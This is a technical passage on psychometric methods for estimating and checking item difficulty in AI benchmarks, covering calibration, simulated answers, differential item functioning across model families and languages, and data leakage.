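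Pairwise comparison ranks items but doesn't calibrate their difficulty. The Bradley–Terry equation resembles the Rasch model, but its unit depends on how consistently the rater chooses, not on how test takers perform. If an AI rater always picks B over A, the estimated distance between them can grow without limit, whether the real gap is 0.2 or 5 logits. Kolesnikova and colleagues suggest adding anchor items to fix the scale, but they didn't test this.

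Absolute ratings have a unit, but they can be biased. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten AI models to rate 1,031 multiple-choice questions from Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 1 to 10. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but they systematically underestimated the difficulty for students. If the bias is about the same for every item, a few anchors are enough to correct it.

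It is hard to make a difficulty rating refer to the right population. When Brant and colleagues described students from different backgrounds in the prompt, the ratings changed only slightly and inconsistently. If an evaluator asks how hard an item would be "for a small open-weight model", the rating may therefore not describe such a model.

Raters of open-ended items should also see the scoring guidance. Kolesnikova and colleagues did not give their AI raters the correct answers, which hardly matters for arithmetic problems. But without the guidance, a rater who misses the ZIP code on the forged letter will think the item only asks for the name of a building.

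### Predicting a difficulty level from the text

If an evaluator already has many items with known difficulties, a program can learn to predict the difficulty of new ones from their wording. The known difficulties are often ordered levels, such as school grades. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025), in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, built OrderedLogitNN for this case. A language model called BERT reads the question and its answer options and produces a single number, the text score. The program then compares this score with a set of cutpoints that it learned from the training items:

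P(level at most k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cutpoint k − text score)))

With three levels and cutpoints of 0 and 2, an item with a text score of 1.5 has an 18% probability of being easy, 44% of being medium and 38% of being hard.

This is the same ordered logistic regression equation that evaluators use for graded answers, but the outcome is the item's difficulty label instead of an answer's grade. Nobody answers the item, so the equation has no ability term and doesn't estimate thresholds between grades.

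Learning the cutpoints avoids simplifications made by ordinary classification and regression. Classification ignores the order of the levels, so it treats mistaking grade 3 for grade 9 as no worse than mistaking it for grade 4. Regression assumes that each step between grades is equally large. Thuy and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used an error score (lower is better) that increases with the distance between the predicted and correct levels and gives rare and common levels equal weight.

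| Method | RACE++ reading questions, 3 levels | ARC science questions, 7 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.167 | 1.030 |
| Classification | 0.133 | 0.720 |
| CORN, an earlier ordinal method | 0.127 | 0.725 |
| OrderedLogitNN | 0.130 | 0.674 |

OrderedLogitNN had a clear advantage only with seven levels. Even there, its top prediction was exactly right for 39% of the questions, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common grade. Its probabilities were still useful. It hardly ever predicted grade 6, which was rare in the training data.

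The labels in both datasets give the school level that a question was meant for, not how many pupils got it right. More pupils may get a hard grade 4 question wrong than an easy grade 5 one. OrderedLogitNN can therefore help sort a large pool of items, but the levels it predicts are no more informative than the labels it was trained on.

### Amortized calibration

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* describes a text-based method that learns from AI models' answers instead of labels. The researchers used right-or-wrong results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets covering both capabilities and safety. The language model Llama-3-8B converts each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a difficulty estimate.

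Ordinary calibration estimates a separate difficulty for each question. The researchers instead put the linear formula into the Rasch model and adjusted the formula's weights to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. Once Llama has processed a new question, the formula can estimate its difficulty without any test taker answering it. The researchers call this amortized calibration because the work of collecting the original answers is spread over all later questions.

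Across the datasets, the predicted difficulties were about as good as ordinary ones at forecasting which held-out answers would pass. This is some of the best evidence for any of these methods on AI models, but it doesn't show that individual predicted difficulties are accurate. The researchers measured the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. AUC depends only on the order of these probabilities, so it can be high even if an item with a difficulty of 3 has a predicted difficulty of 2.

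The researchers also trained a language model to write new questions at a requested difficulty. On test requests, the average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was 0.15. However, they had trained the generator against the same predictor that measured this gap, and they kept the best of 64 candidates for each request. A better test would compare the requested difficulty with AI models' actual results. The researchers had 35 language models answer generated questions for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For the eight models held out for testing, abilities estimated from the generated and original questions correlated at 0.81. This suggests that the two sets of questions measure similar things, but not that each new question has the requested difficulty.

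A predictor that takes only the question as input also can't account for changes in the scoring guidance. For example, changing a criterion from "at least one" to "all" can make an item much harder. For open-ended items, the predictor's input should include the rubric, and its training data should include items with similar rubrics.

An evaluator also can't tell from a list of 4,096 numbers why an item is hard. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) presents a more readable approach, also based on right-or-wrong answers from language models. After a Rasch calibration, the researchers give an AI model groups of hard and easy questions, and it proposes plain-language explanations for the difference. They keep the explanations that best account for the difficulty of held-out questions. An evaluator can then judge whether an item is hard for a good reason, such as the number of reasoning steps,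 or a bad one, such as ambiguous wording.

### Describing what an item demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) replaces a single difficulty value with a profile of demands. An AI model uses written rubrics to rate each item on 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning, knowledge and attention, as well as features such as how easy the answer is to guess. Each scale runs from 0 for a negligible demand to "5+" for a demand beyond the rubric's highest example. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with almost 290,000 ratings. The forged letter would probably get a low level for quantitative reasoning and higher ones for attention and historical knowledge.

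In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues run an AI model on items annotated with demand levels. They then train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from those levels whether the model will succeed. For a new item, the annotator rates the demands and the assessor estimates the model's chance of success, even if no AI model has ever answered the item. The demand levels can be reused for every AI model, but each new model has to answer some annotated items before its own assessor can make predictions.

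A profile can capture differences that a single difficulty value can't. Suppose item P has a level of 4 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while item Q has the reverse. P will be easier for a model with broad knowledge and weak reasoning, and Q will be easier for a model with the opposite strengths. A single scale would order the items the same way for both models, so its prediction would be misleading for at least one of them.

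An assessor's accuracy needs to be compared with a suitable baseline. If an AI model passes 90% of a benchmark, always predicting a pass is right 90% of the time without using any information about the items. Accuracy on familiar benchmarks is also a weaker test than accuracy on a new one, because similar items may share features that the assessor has already learned. Even an accurate assessor doesn't provide thresholds for partial credit unless it was trained on graded results.

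Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's profile doesn't depend on which other AI models the evaluator tested. But the scales still have a human reference point. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), researchers tie the levels to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

level = −log(share who would succeed)

With a base-10 logarithm, an item that one person in 10 could solve is at level 1, and an item that one in 1,000 could solve is at level 3. Since nobody has tested a random sample of the whole world, an AI model estimates the share of people who could solve each item by adjusting results from narrower groups. The levels are easier to interpret than a panel's logits, but they depend on that adjustment. Also, a task that few people can do may be easy for an AI model.

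The annotator can misjudge an item, just as a rater can. The open-ended top category is another weakness for frontier tests, because two items at "5+" may differ greatly in difficulty.

### Simulating open-ended answers with SMART

Instead of predicting difficulty directly, an evaluator can generate answers from artificial test takers, grade them and calibrate the items in the usual way. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, did this for students' open-ended answers, including some with partial credit. They point out that simulation could also reduce the risk of sensitive items leaking from a pretest. The method still needs real answers to similar items, and it works as follows:

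1. Fit an IRT model to real students' scores to estimate each student's ability and each training item's difficulty.
2. Train a small language model to write a student's answer, given the item and the student's ability.
3. Show the language model pairs of real answers to the same item, and train it to prefer the one whose score is more likely for a student of that ability.
4. Generate thousands of answers to new items, with the same spread of abilities as the real students.
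5. Grade the answers with a second trained language model.
6. Fit the IRT model to these grades to estimate the new items' difficulties.

The third step distinguishes SMART from ordinary training on student answers. For a weak student, it trains the simulator to prefer an answer that earned 0 over one that earned full marks.

Scarlatos and colleagues tested SMART on 49 reading questions for American sixth graders, scored 0, 1 or 2, and 50 Java programming problems, scored by the share of test cases passed. They used the generalized partial credit model for the reading questions and a continuous-score model for the programming problems. The table gives the correlation with difficulties estimated from real students, with the typical error in brackets.

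| Method | Reading questions | Java problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by Llama 3.1 70B, with random examples | 0.12 (1.04) | 0.25 (0.65) |
| Difficulty of the most similar known items | 0.60 (0.68) | 0.19 (0.67) |
| Simulated answers without the third step | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.43 (0.56) |
| SMART | 0.67 (0.62) | 0.39 (0.59) |

SMART did best on the reading questions, but copying the difficulty of the most similar known question was nearly as good and needs no simulation. On the Java problems, leaving out the third step gave slightly better results on both measures. Each round tested only about ten items, so small differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only each item's overall difficulty, so it doesn't show whether simulated answers can locate the separate thresholds for partial and full credit.

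The third step had a much clearer effect on the answers themselves. On the reading questions, the correlation between the ability the simulator was told to imitate and the score of its answer was 0.77 with SMART and 0.52 without the third step. The correlation was only 0.02 when the researchers described the ability in a prompt without training the model on student answers. Asking a language model to answer like a weak student is therefore not enough, at least with the small Llama models in this study.

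SMART still overestimated the difficulty of questions that require higher-order thinking, such as summarizing a passage's main idea. Even when told to imitate a strong student, the simulator often just listed facts from the passage, which earned only partial credit. An item looks harder than it is when the simulator can't produce the answers that strong test takers would give.

### Why missing weak answers make items look easy

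The opposite happens when a simulator can't produce weak answers. Suppose half of a population has an ability of −2 and the other half an ability of 2. On a pass-or-fail item of difficulty 0, the two groups pass 12% and 88% of the time. If the simulated weak students answer as well as students of ability 0, they pass 50% of the time. An evaluator who still treats their ability as −2 will estimate the item's difficulty at about −1.6. On a graded item, the lower threshold is affected most, because it depends on answers that earn no credit.

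*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* shows how large this gap can be, using human calibration as the benchmark. The researchers calibrated 14 items on responses from 6,245 Korean adults using the rating scale model. They then had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 invented people with matching demographics. Respondents rate their own digital skills using four response categories, so the items are graded but not open-ended. Difficulty here means how much skill a person must report to agree that they can do a task.

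People chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers about PCs and 13.7% of those about mobile devices, while the personas chose it in 0.2% and 0.3%. On the human scale, the personas' average ability was too high by 2.4 logits for PCs and 0.9 for mobile devices. A test developer who assumed that the personas were as skilled as the people they represented would have underestimated the items' difficulty by about those amounts.

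Better prompts hardly helped. The most successful change was to add details about a matching real person's devices and internet use, and even then the lowest category made up only 1.3% of answers. Some of those personas were described as not having used the internet in the past month, yet they chose the lowest category for only 17% of the PC items, compared with 78% for real people in the same situation.

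The researchers also re-estimated the item difficulties from the personas' answers, keeping the steps between categories fixed at their human values and setting the average difficulty to 0 to remove any overall shift. The rank correlations with the human difficulties were 0.79 for PCs and 0.68 for mobile devices. The personas' difficulties were spread over 4.05 logits for PCs and 4.30 for mobile devices, about twice as widely as the human difficulties, at 1.86 and 2.17.

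Nearly all of the extra spread comes from the malware-scanning task, which the personas rated about 1.8 logits harder, relative to the other tasks, than people did. Without it, the spreads are almost the same as the human ones, at 1.4 and 1.2 logits compared with 1.3 and 1.4. But the rank correlations fall to about 0.66 and 0.49, because everyone agreed that malware scanning was the hardest task. With so few items on each scale, one obvious item can make the ranking look better than it is. Dividing all the difficulties by two would be the wrong correction, because it would squeeze together the items that already had about the right spread.

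Evaluators of AI models have little need to simulate weak respondents, because they can usually run real weak models as part of a reference panel. They do lack future models, which are hard to simulate because a simulator can't reliably write correct answers to problems beyond its own ability.

### Choosing a method and using its estimates

| Method | What it needs | Population the difficulty refers to | Result | Main evidence |
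|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | Item, scoring guidance and raters | Whoever the rater imagines | A value that is often biased | Human examinees, right or wrong |
| Pairwise comparison | The same, plus many comparisons | Whoever the rater imagines | An order, unless anchors fix the scale | Pupils, right or wrong |
| OrderedLogitNN | Many items with difficulty levels | Whoever the labels describe | An ordered level with probabilities | School-level labels on multiple-choice questions |
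| Amortized calibration | Many items with AI models' results | The AI models in the calibration | A value in logits | AI models, right or wrong |
| ADeLe | Rubrics, an annotator and results from each model to be predicted | Roughly the world's human population | Levels on 18 scales | AI models |
| SMART | Real graded answers to similar items | The students who gave those answers | A value on the students' scale | Students, graded and continuous scores |
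| Prompted personas | Items and descriptions of people | Unclear, because the answers match the people poorly | A rough order | Adults' graded self-ratings |

For a new open-ended AI test, amortized calibration is the closest substitute for a pretest, but only if the evaluator has results on many similar items. Without them, pairwise comparison is a reasonable way to sort the items by difficulty before choosing which ones to pretest.

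Even predictions that correlate well with difficulty leave a lot of uncertainty about a single item. Suppose difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits and correlate 0.7 with the predictions. The typical error is then 2 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 1.4 logits. Two pass-or-fail answers from different models whose ability matches the item's difficulty would give about the same standard error.

A predicted difficulty is most useful as the center of a prior for a small pretest. With eight answers from models well matched to the item, adding the prediction reduces the standard error from about 0.71 to 0.63 logits. With 40 answers, it reduces the error only from 0.32 to 0.31. The evaluator should set the width of the prior from the prediction errors on items that weren't used to build the predictor, and widen it when the new items or models differ from those that were used.

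## When difficulty estimates hold across model populations

Evaluators mostly apply item difficulties to AI models that were not part of the calibration. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, hold each item's difficulty and discrimination fixed when they score a new model with Fluid Benchmarking. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommended IRT for AI partly because it lets evaluators directly compare systems that took different items. Both uses depend on invariance, meaning that an item has the same difficulty in every population of models once the difficulty scales are linked.

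More exactly, an item is invariant if models of equal ability have the same chance of each grade, whatever group they belong to:

P(score k, given ability and group) = P(score k, given ability)

An item is invariant if models with the same ability have the same probability of receiving each grade, whichever group they belong to. This must hold at every level of ability. A group could be a model family, a generation of models or all models with web search. Pass rates on an invariant item can still differ between groups if their abilities differ. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 in two families, and the models in family A have an ability of 1 while those in family B have an ability of 0. The pass rates are 62% and 38%, but the item is invariant because the difference comes from ability.

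The Rasch model guarantees invariance only if one equation, with one difficulty per item, describes all the models. Suppose items P and Q have difficulties of 0 and 1 in family A, but 1 and 0 in family B. The Rasch model can fit perfectly within each family, even though Q is harder for family A and P is harder for family B. If an evaluator fits it to an equal mix of equally able models from both families, both items get a difficulty of about 0.5, which is wrong for every model. A good fit on a reference panel is therefore evidence only about models like those on the panel.

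### Same order, same spacing or same curves

Items can keep the same order of difficulty for new models while the spacing between them changes. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for older models, and −1, 0 and 3 for newer ones. The rank correlation is 1, so an evaluator could still sort the items from easy to hard. But a model of ability 1 passes the hardest item 50% of the time in the older population and 12% of the time in the newer one. Comparing models that took different items requires the same spacing as well as the same order.

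Even when the spacing between item difficulties stays the same across model populations, predicting scores also requires each item's discrimination to carry over. For graded items, every threshold must carry over too, because items with the same average threshold can produce very different grades, like the wide and narrow items described earlier. Reports of stable difficulties often rely on a rank correlation, which tests only whether the items stay in the same order.

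### Testing a graded item for DIF

A failure of invariance is called differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose that, after linking, an item has a difficulty of 0.5 in family A and 1.5 in family B. Models of ability 1 then pass it with probability 0.62 in family A and 0.38 in family B. These are the same pass rates as before, but now the models are equally able, so the item has DIF. If five items on a 20-item test behave like this, an evaluator who uses family A's difficulties will underestimate the ability of family B's models by about 0.25 logits.

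A test for DIF therefore has to compare models of equal ability. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' numerical answers to the same items in Chinese and English, but does not treat the differences as DIF because the analysis does not adjust for an underlying trait.

For graded scores, ordered logistic regression provides a fairly simple test:

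1. Estimate each model's ability from the other items on the test.
2. Predict the item's grade from ability alone.
3. Add the group to the equation. If the fit improves by more than chance, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every ability, which is called uniform DIF.
4. Add the interaction between ability and group. If the fit improves again, the item's discrimination differs between the groups, which is called nonuniform DIF.

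The full equation is:

logit P(score at least k) = a × ability + g × group + h × ability × group − cutpoint k

Here group is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. In the example above, with a discrimination of 1, a is 1, g is −1 and h is 0. When h is 0, the difference in difficulty is −g/a, which is 1 logit in this example.

At each step, the evaluator can use the same chi-squared test as for shared cutpoints, with one degree of freedom and a 5% limit of 3.84. Suppose the log-likelihood is −61.0 with ability alone, −57.5 with the group added and −57.2 with the interaction added as well. Doubling the gains gives 7.0 and 0.6, so the item shows uniform DIF but no clear sign of nonuniform DIF. On a test of 200 items, about ten would exceed the limit by chance, so the evaluator should also control the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. Items with DIF also distort the ability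 estimates, so it makes sense to re-estimate abilities without the flagged items and then repeat the test.

The group term moves every threshold by the same amount, which can hide a difference at only one threshold. Suppose an item has thresholds of −1 and 1 in family A and −1 and 2 in family B, perhaps because family B often leaves out a warning required for full marks. The estimated shift will fall between 0 and 1 logit, which is wrong for both thresholds. Separate regressions for "at least partially correct" and "fully correct" would show that only the upper threshold differs.

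These tests need many models. If every model has an ability of 1 and answers the pass-or-fail item from the example once, an evaluator needs about 67 models in each family for an 80% chance of detecting the one-logit difference. A panel of 20 models could easily miss it, so a nonsignificant result from a small panel is poor evidence of invariance. In a large panel, even a tiny shift can be significant, so evaluators should report the size of the shift in logits as well as the test result.

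### Evidence from translated items

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested whether item parameters stay stable when the items are translated. The researchers ran 102 language models on 250 grade-school math problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. Essentially the same models were tested on every version of each test, so the study varied the items' language rather than the population of models. All answers were scored right or wrong.

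The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of languages:

| Item parameter | Math problems | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, Rasch model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Difficulty, 2PL | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Discrimination, 2PL | About 0.10 | About 0.10 |

Difficulty estimates transferred between languages much better than discrimination estimates, although a correlation of 0.5 still leaves a lot of disagreement. On the math problems, the correlation for difficulty ranged from 0.72 between German and Russian to 0.19 between French and Telugu. Noise probably isn't the main reason for the low discrimination correlations, because when the researchers split the models in half and calibrated each half separately, the two sets of parameters agreed well within each language.

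They also used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and tested the rest for DIF relative to English. On average, 48.3% of the tested math problems and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions shifted significantly in difficulty. The average shift was 1.14 logits for the math problems and 1.50 for MMLU. These percentages exclude the anchors, so if no anchor had DIF, about 36% of all the math problems would have it. The test also used Rasch difficulties, so some of the apparent shifts in difficulty may be differences in discrimination.

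The instability of discrimination also affected item selection. The researchers chose the most informative half of the items in one language, then checked how well those items ranked held-out models in another. On MMLU, the typical rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 when they chose items with the Rasch model and 0.78 with the 2PL. On the math problems, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.96. Choosing items by average accuracy worked as well as using the Rasch model on both tests, so these results give little reason to use IRT for item selection. They are stronger evidence against relying on discrimination estimates from another population, at least for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the only ones in the study.

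### Evidence from model families

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied differential item functioning (DIF) between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They used right-or-wrong results on five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. They predicted whether each model would answer an item correctly from the item's easiness and a set of model abilities, which they estimated without using family labels. They measured DIF as the differences between families on an item that remained after this prediction.

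To keep a model's own results from influencing the choice of items used to score it, they divided the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves. They measured DIF on one half and kept the 50% of items with the smallest differences between families, balanced by subject and easiness. They used those items to score models from the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length and balance.

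The overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full and low-DIF tests. Close comparisons were much less stable. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed by low-DIF items | Order reversed by random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
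| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, when two models were nearly tied on the full test, the leader also led on the low-DIF items barely more than half the time. On WinoGrande, by contrast, low-DIF items reversed no more pairs than randomly chosen items did.

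Near-tied models within the same family also reversed more often than with random items, by about 10 percentage points on the four affected benchmarks, so differences between families do not explain all of the extra reversals. The effect between families was 7 to 18 points larger. When Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with a different method, the extra reversals on those benchmarks ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points, compared with 16.9 to 28.6 in the table.

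The same items tended to favor the same families in both halves of the data. The typical correlation between the two sets of family effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across benchmarks. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This is good evidence that family DIF is real, but many items flagged in one sample would not be flagged in another.

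Zheng and Yang looked for an explanation by comparing 250 high-DIF items with similar low-DIF ones. Two AI annotators labeled the content of each item without knowing which group it came from, and no content feature reliably separated the groups. No family gained consistently from low-DIF scoring. A family may do better on some items because it has a skill the test is supposed to measure, so the low-DIF test is not necessarily fairer.

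The adjustment used between 8 and 128 ability dimensions, depending on the benchmark and the half. An evaluator who uses a single ability scale would probably find larger family differences, because differences in other abilities would also show up as DIF.

### Evidence from individual models

An item can also be unusually easy or hard for a particular model. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed right-or-wrong results from 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. A Phi model and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained by distillation differed by only 14 correct answers overall, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other wrong.

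Luck can make two models disagree on an item, so frequent disagreement does not by itself show that the Rasch model fails. If two equally able models each have a 50% chance of passing an item, they will get different results half the time. Differences across whole tasks are better evidence. On 250 questions about adjective order, the Phi model got 92.0% right and the DeepSeek model got 56.0%. On 250 questions about geometric shapes, Phi got 21.6% and DeepSeek got 55.6%. In log-odds, Phi was about 2.2 ahead on the first task and 1.5 behind on the second. Under the Rasch model, the more able model should be ahead on both.

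Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model by placing every model and item on a two-dimensional map:

log-odds of passing = ability − difficulty − distance between model and item

Two models with the same ability can then have different chances of getting an item right, because one is closer to it on the map. The researchers used 100 of the models to test whether the distances helped predict results left out of the fit. Their baseline already let each model's ability vary by task and by the item's correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Adding distances reduced prediction error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten splits of the data. But the held-out results came from models and items already in the fit, so this doesn't show that the map would work for a new model.

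On some tasks, which items a model passed depended largely on the correct answer. On 250 logic puzzles, one model passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another did the reverse. Each model would get these results by always giving the same answer. A similar habit could affect results on open-ended items, even though they have no answer options. For example, a model that questions the authenticity of every document would pass the forged-letter item but do badly on items with genuine letters.

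Correcting for such habits does not always improve the results. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues adjusted the scores for models' tendencies toward particular option labels. The adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88. Before correcting for a habit, an evaluator has to decide whether it is part of what the test should measure.

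### The RIDE stability check

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, report much more stable difficulties. They calibrated 2,000 math questions on right-or-wrong answers from 35 language models, then added more language models and refitted the Rasch model. The Kendall correlation between the original and refitted difficulties was 0.997 after adding two weaker models and 0.995 after adding five models.

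This is a weak test, because the original 35 models supply most of the data in both fits. Suppose 20 of 35 equally able models pass an item and all five new models fail it. Adding the new models lowers the pass rate from 57% to 50%, which raises the estimated difficulty by only about 0.29 logits. A calibration on the five new models alone would give no finite difficulty estimate for the item.

The usual RIDE procedure gives the new models even less influence because it adds 400 simulated respondents based on the answers of the original 35 models. The near-perfect correlations suggest that the check included these simulated respondents, in which case the five new models made up only about 1% of the rows. If pass rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across questions, luck in the five new models' answers would reduce the correlation to roughly 0.94 without the simulated respondents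 and about 0.995 with them.

Li and colleagues could test stability better by calibrating the questions separately on two groups of real models with no family in common. They calibrated on the 11 Qwen models alone, but compared the resulting difficulties with human ratings rather than with difficulties estimated from the other 24 models.

### When an item needs several skills

DIF often arises because an item depends on a skill that the rest of the test doesn't measure. Suppose a chemistry item depends equally on chemistry and math:

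log-odds of passing = 0.5 × chemistry + 0.5 × math − difficulty

Models in families A and B all have a chemistry ability of 1, but math ability is 1 in family A and 3 in family B. On a scale that measures only chemistry, the item looks one logit easier for family B. In this equation, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other, and Zhou and colleagues call such abilities compensatory. If an item requires both skills, better math may not help a model that lacks the chemistry.

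The sign to look for is a group of items that share a skill, all shift in the same direction, and have scores that remain correlated after the evaluator accounts for overall ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, to check whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or something else, such as a formatting artifact.

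Linking can't fix this, because it moves every item by the same amount. Dropping the item is reasonable if the extra skill is irrelevant, such as parsing unusually complicated wording in a chemistry test. If the skill matters, dropping the item would narrow the test, so it is better to estimate that skill separately. Recalibrating on newer models doesn't solve the problem for long, because the next family may have a different balance of skills.

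### When models gain tools or new reasoning methods

Web search makes the forged-letter item easier, and running code helps with long calculations, but neither is much use for judging the tone of a poem. Running the same model with and without a tool is the best way to see the tool's effect. If every item gets easier by the same amount, such as one logit, the model's ability has risen and the difficulties still hold. If only the factual questions get easier with search, those items have differential item functioning (DIF) between models with and without it.

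An evaluator can't always tell from the results alone which items changed in difficulty. Suppose search makes 60 of 100 items two logits easier and leaves the other 40 unchanged. Pass rates would be the same if the models' ability had risen by two logits and the 40 items had become two logits harder. Linking on the median difference would lead to the second explanation, because most of the items moved together. The evaluator has to use knowledge of the items to pick anchors that search shouldn't affect.

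With suitable anchors, linking puts the new results on the old scale, and the evaluator can recalibrate the affected items on models that have the tool. Both sets of difficulties are worth keeping, since some models will still take the test without the tool. Dropping the affected items would be a mistake if looking things up is part of the capability being tested.

A new reasoning method can change an item's score thresholds unevenly. If models start checking their answers for missing steps, partially correct answers may become complete while wrong answers stay wrong. The threshold for full credit would then fall more than the threshold for partial credit. A pass-or-fail score that counts partial credit as a pass would not show this change.

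### When items leak into training data

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) list accidental exposure to test data as one reason why benchmark performance changes, along with routine training and deliberate fine-tuning. A leaked item gets easier only for models that trained on it. A model of ability 0 should pass an item of difficulty 3 about 5% of the time, so a model that reliably passes several such items is worth investigating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that failing easy items while passing much harder ones is surprising even if the total score is ordinary. But an unusual strength can produce the same pattern. Comparing the suspect items with unpublished ones on the same subject helps distinguish such a strength from leakage.

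Rewording an item is a less specific test for a leak, because accuracy can also drop if models are sensitive to wording. When Li and colleagues reworded math questions without changing the depth of reasoning, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.6% on the easy questions and from 62.5% to 43.8% on the hard ones. They interpret this as sensitivity to wording, though memorized answers could also contribute.

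Wrong answer keys can provide better evidence, because a capable model has little reason to agree with them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted an item response model to right-or-wrong results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, totaling 20,986 items before filtering. They looked for items on which success became less likely as ability rose. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% appeared to have a wrong key, according to labels that relied on AI judges. One reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel can't tell whether it had trained on the benchmark data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

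Evaluators should drop leaked items when scoring exposed models and stop using them as anchors. Recalibrating a leaked item would give it a low difficulty that applies only to exposed models. With an open-ended item, the rubric may leak as well as the question. A model that knows every criterion can earn full marks, so the upper threshold might fall the most. Items with known wrong keys shouldn't count toward a score, but they are worth keeping to check for leaks.

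### When new models are beyond the panel's range

Tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of the benchmarks it examined were saturated, older ones more often. Keeping the test data private made no difference, which suggests that leaks are not the main cause of saturation.

A new model that gets the top grade on almost every item has a very uncertain ability estimate. The items may still follow the same curves, so the uncertainty isn't necessarily a sign of differential item functioning (DIF). But nobody has tested those curves at such high abilities, as with the models outside the panel's range in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation.

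A small error in the curve can cause a large error in a strong model's ability estimate. Suppose a flaw in the scoring instructions causes even perfect answers to fail 10% of the time. A model of ability 4 would then pass about 88% of items of difficulty 0, instead of about 98%. The ability estimate from the Rasch model would then be about 2.0, half the true value. For a model of ability 0, the same flaw lowers the estimate by only 0.2. When a strong model fails items well below its level, it is therefore worth checking the scoring before lowering the ability estimate.

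The evaluator needs harder items and a new calibration that includes models strong enough to reach the upper thresholds. Linking can't supply the missing evidence, and dropping the easy items saves money but doesn't make the test harder. The old items are still useful for linking if some models score between the extremes on both the old and new items.

### Predicting the grades of newer models

A convincing validation would use the difficulties as evaluators do. The evaluator would calibrate the items on models released before a certain date, fix the thresholds, discriminations, rubrics and grader, and then test newer models from families not used in calibration. A new generation of a family already used in calibration would be a weaker test, although it can still differ from its predecessors. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) followed four open-source model lines over three generations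 each and found larger shifts in trust benchmark scores than chance would explain.

The evaluator would estimate each new model's ability from half of the items and use it to predict the probability of each grade on the other half, then swap the halves. Using the same answers to estimate ability and check the predictions would make the difficulty estimates look more accurate than they are.

The predictions also need to be compared with two other forecasts. The first gives every item the same forecast, based on the new model's overall share of each grade. If predictions from the old difficulties are no more accurate than this, the old difficulties don't help predict results on individual items. The second uses difficulties freshly calibrated on other new models, and comparing against it shows how much accuracy the old calibration has lost.

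Predicting each grade can reveal errors that a pass rate would hide. Take an item with graded response thresholds of −1 and 1 and a discrimination of 1. For 100 new models of ability 1, the expected grades are 12 incorrect, 38 partially correct and 50 correct. Suppose the actual counts are 10, 20 and 70. The share with at least partial credit is 90%, close to the predicted 88%, but the upper threshold has fallen from 1 to about 0.15.

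No published study appears to have done this with graded scores from newer models in unseen families. Several come close in one respect:

| Study | Type of score | What it tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Graded, treated as continuous | Ability estimates for configurations left out of the calibration | Separation by family and date, and predictions of each grade |
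| Balkır and colleagues | Continuous | Rankings of models from families left out of the calibration | Separation by date and predictions of each grade |
| Wang and colleagues | Pass or fail | Short and full tests of models from new families | Predictions on items not used to estimate ability |

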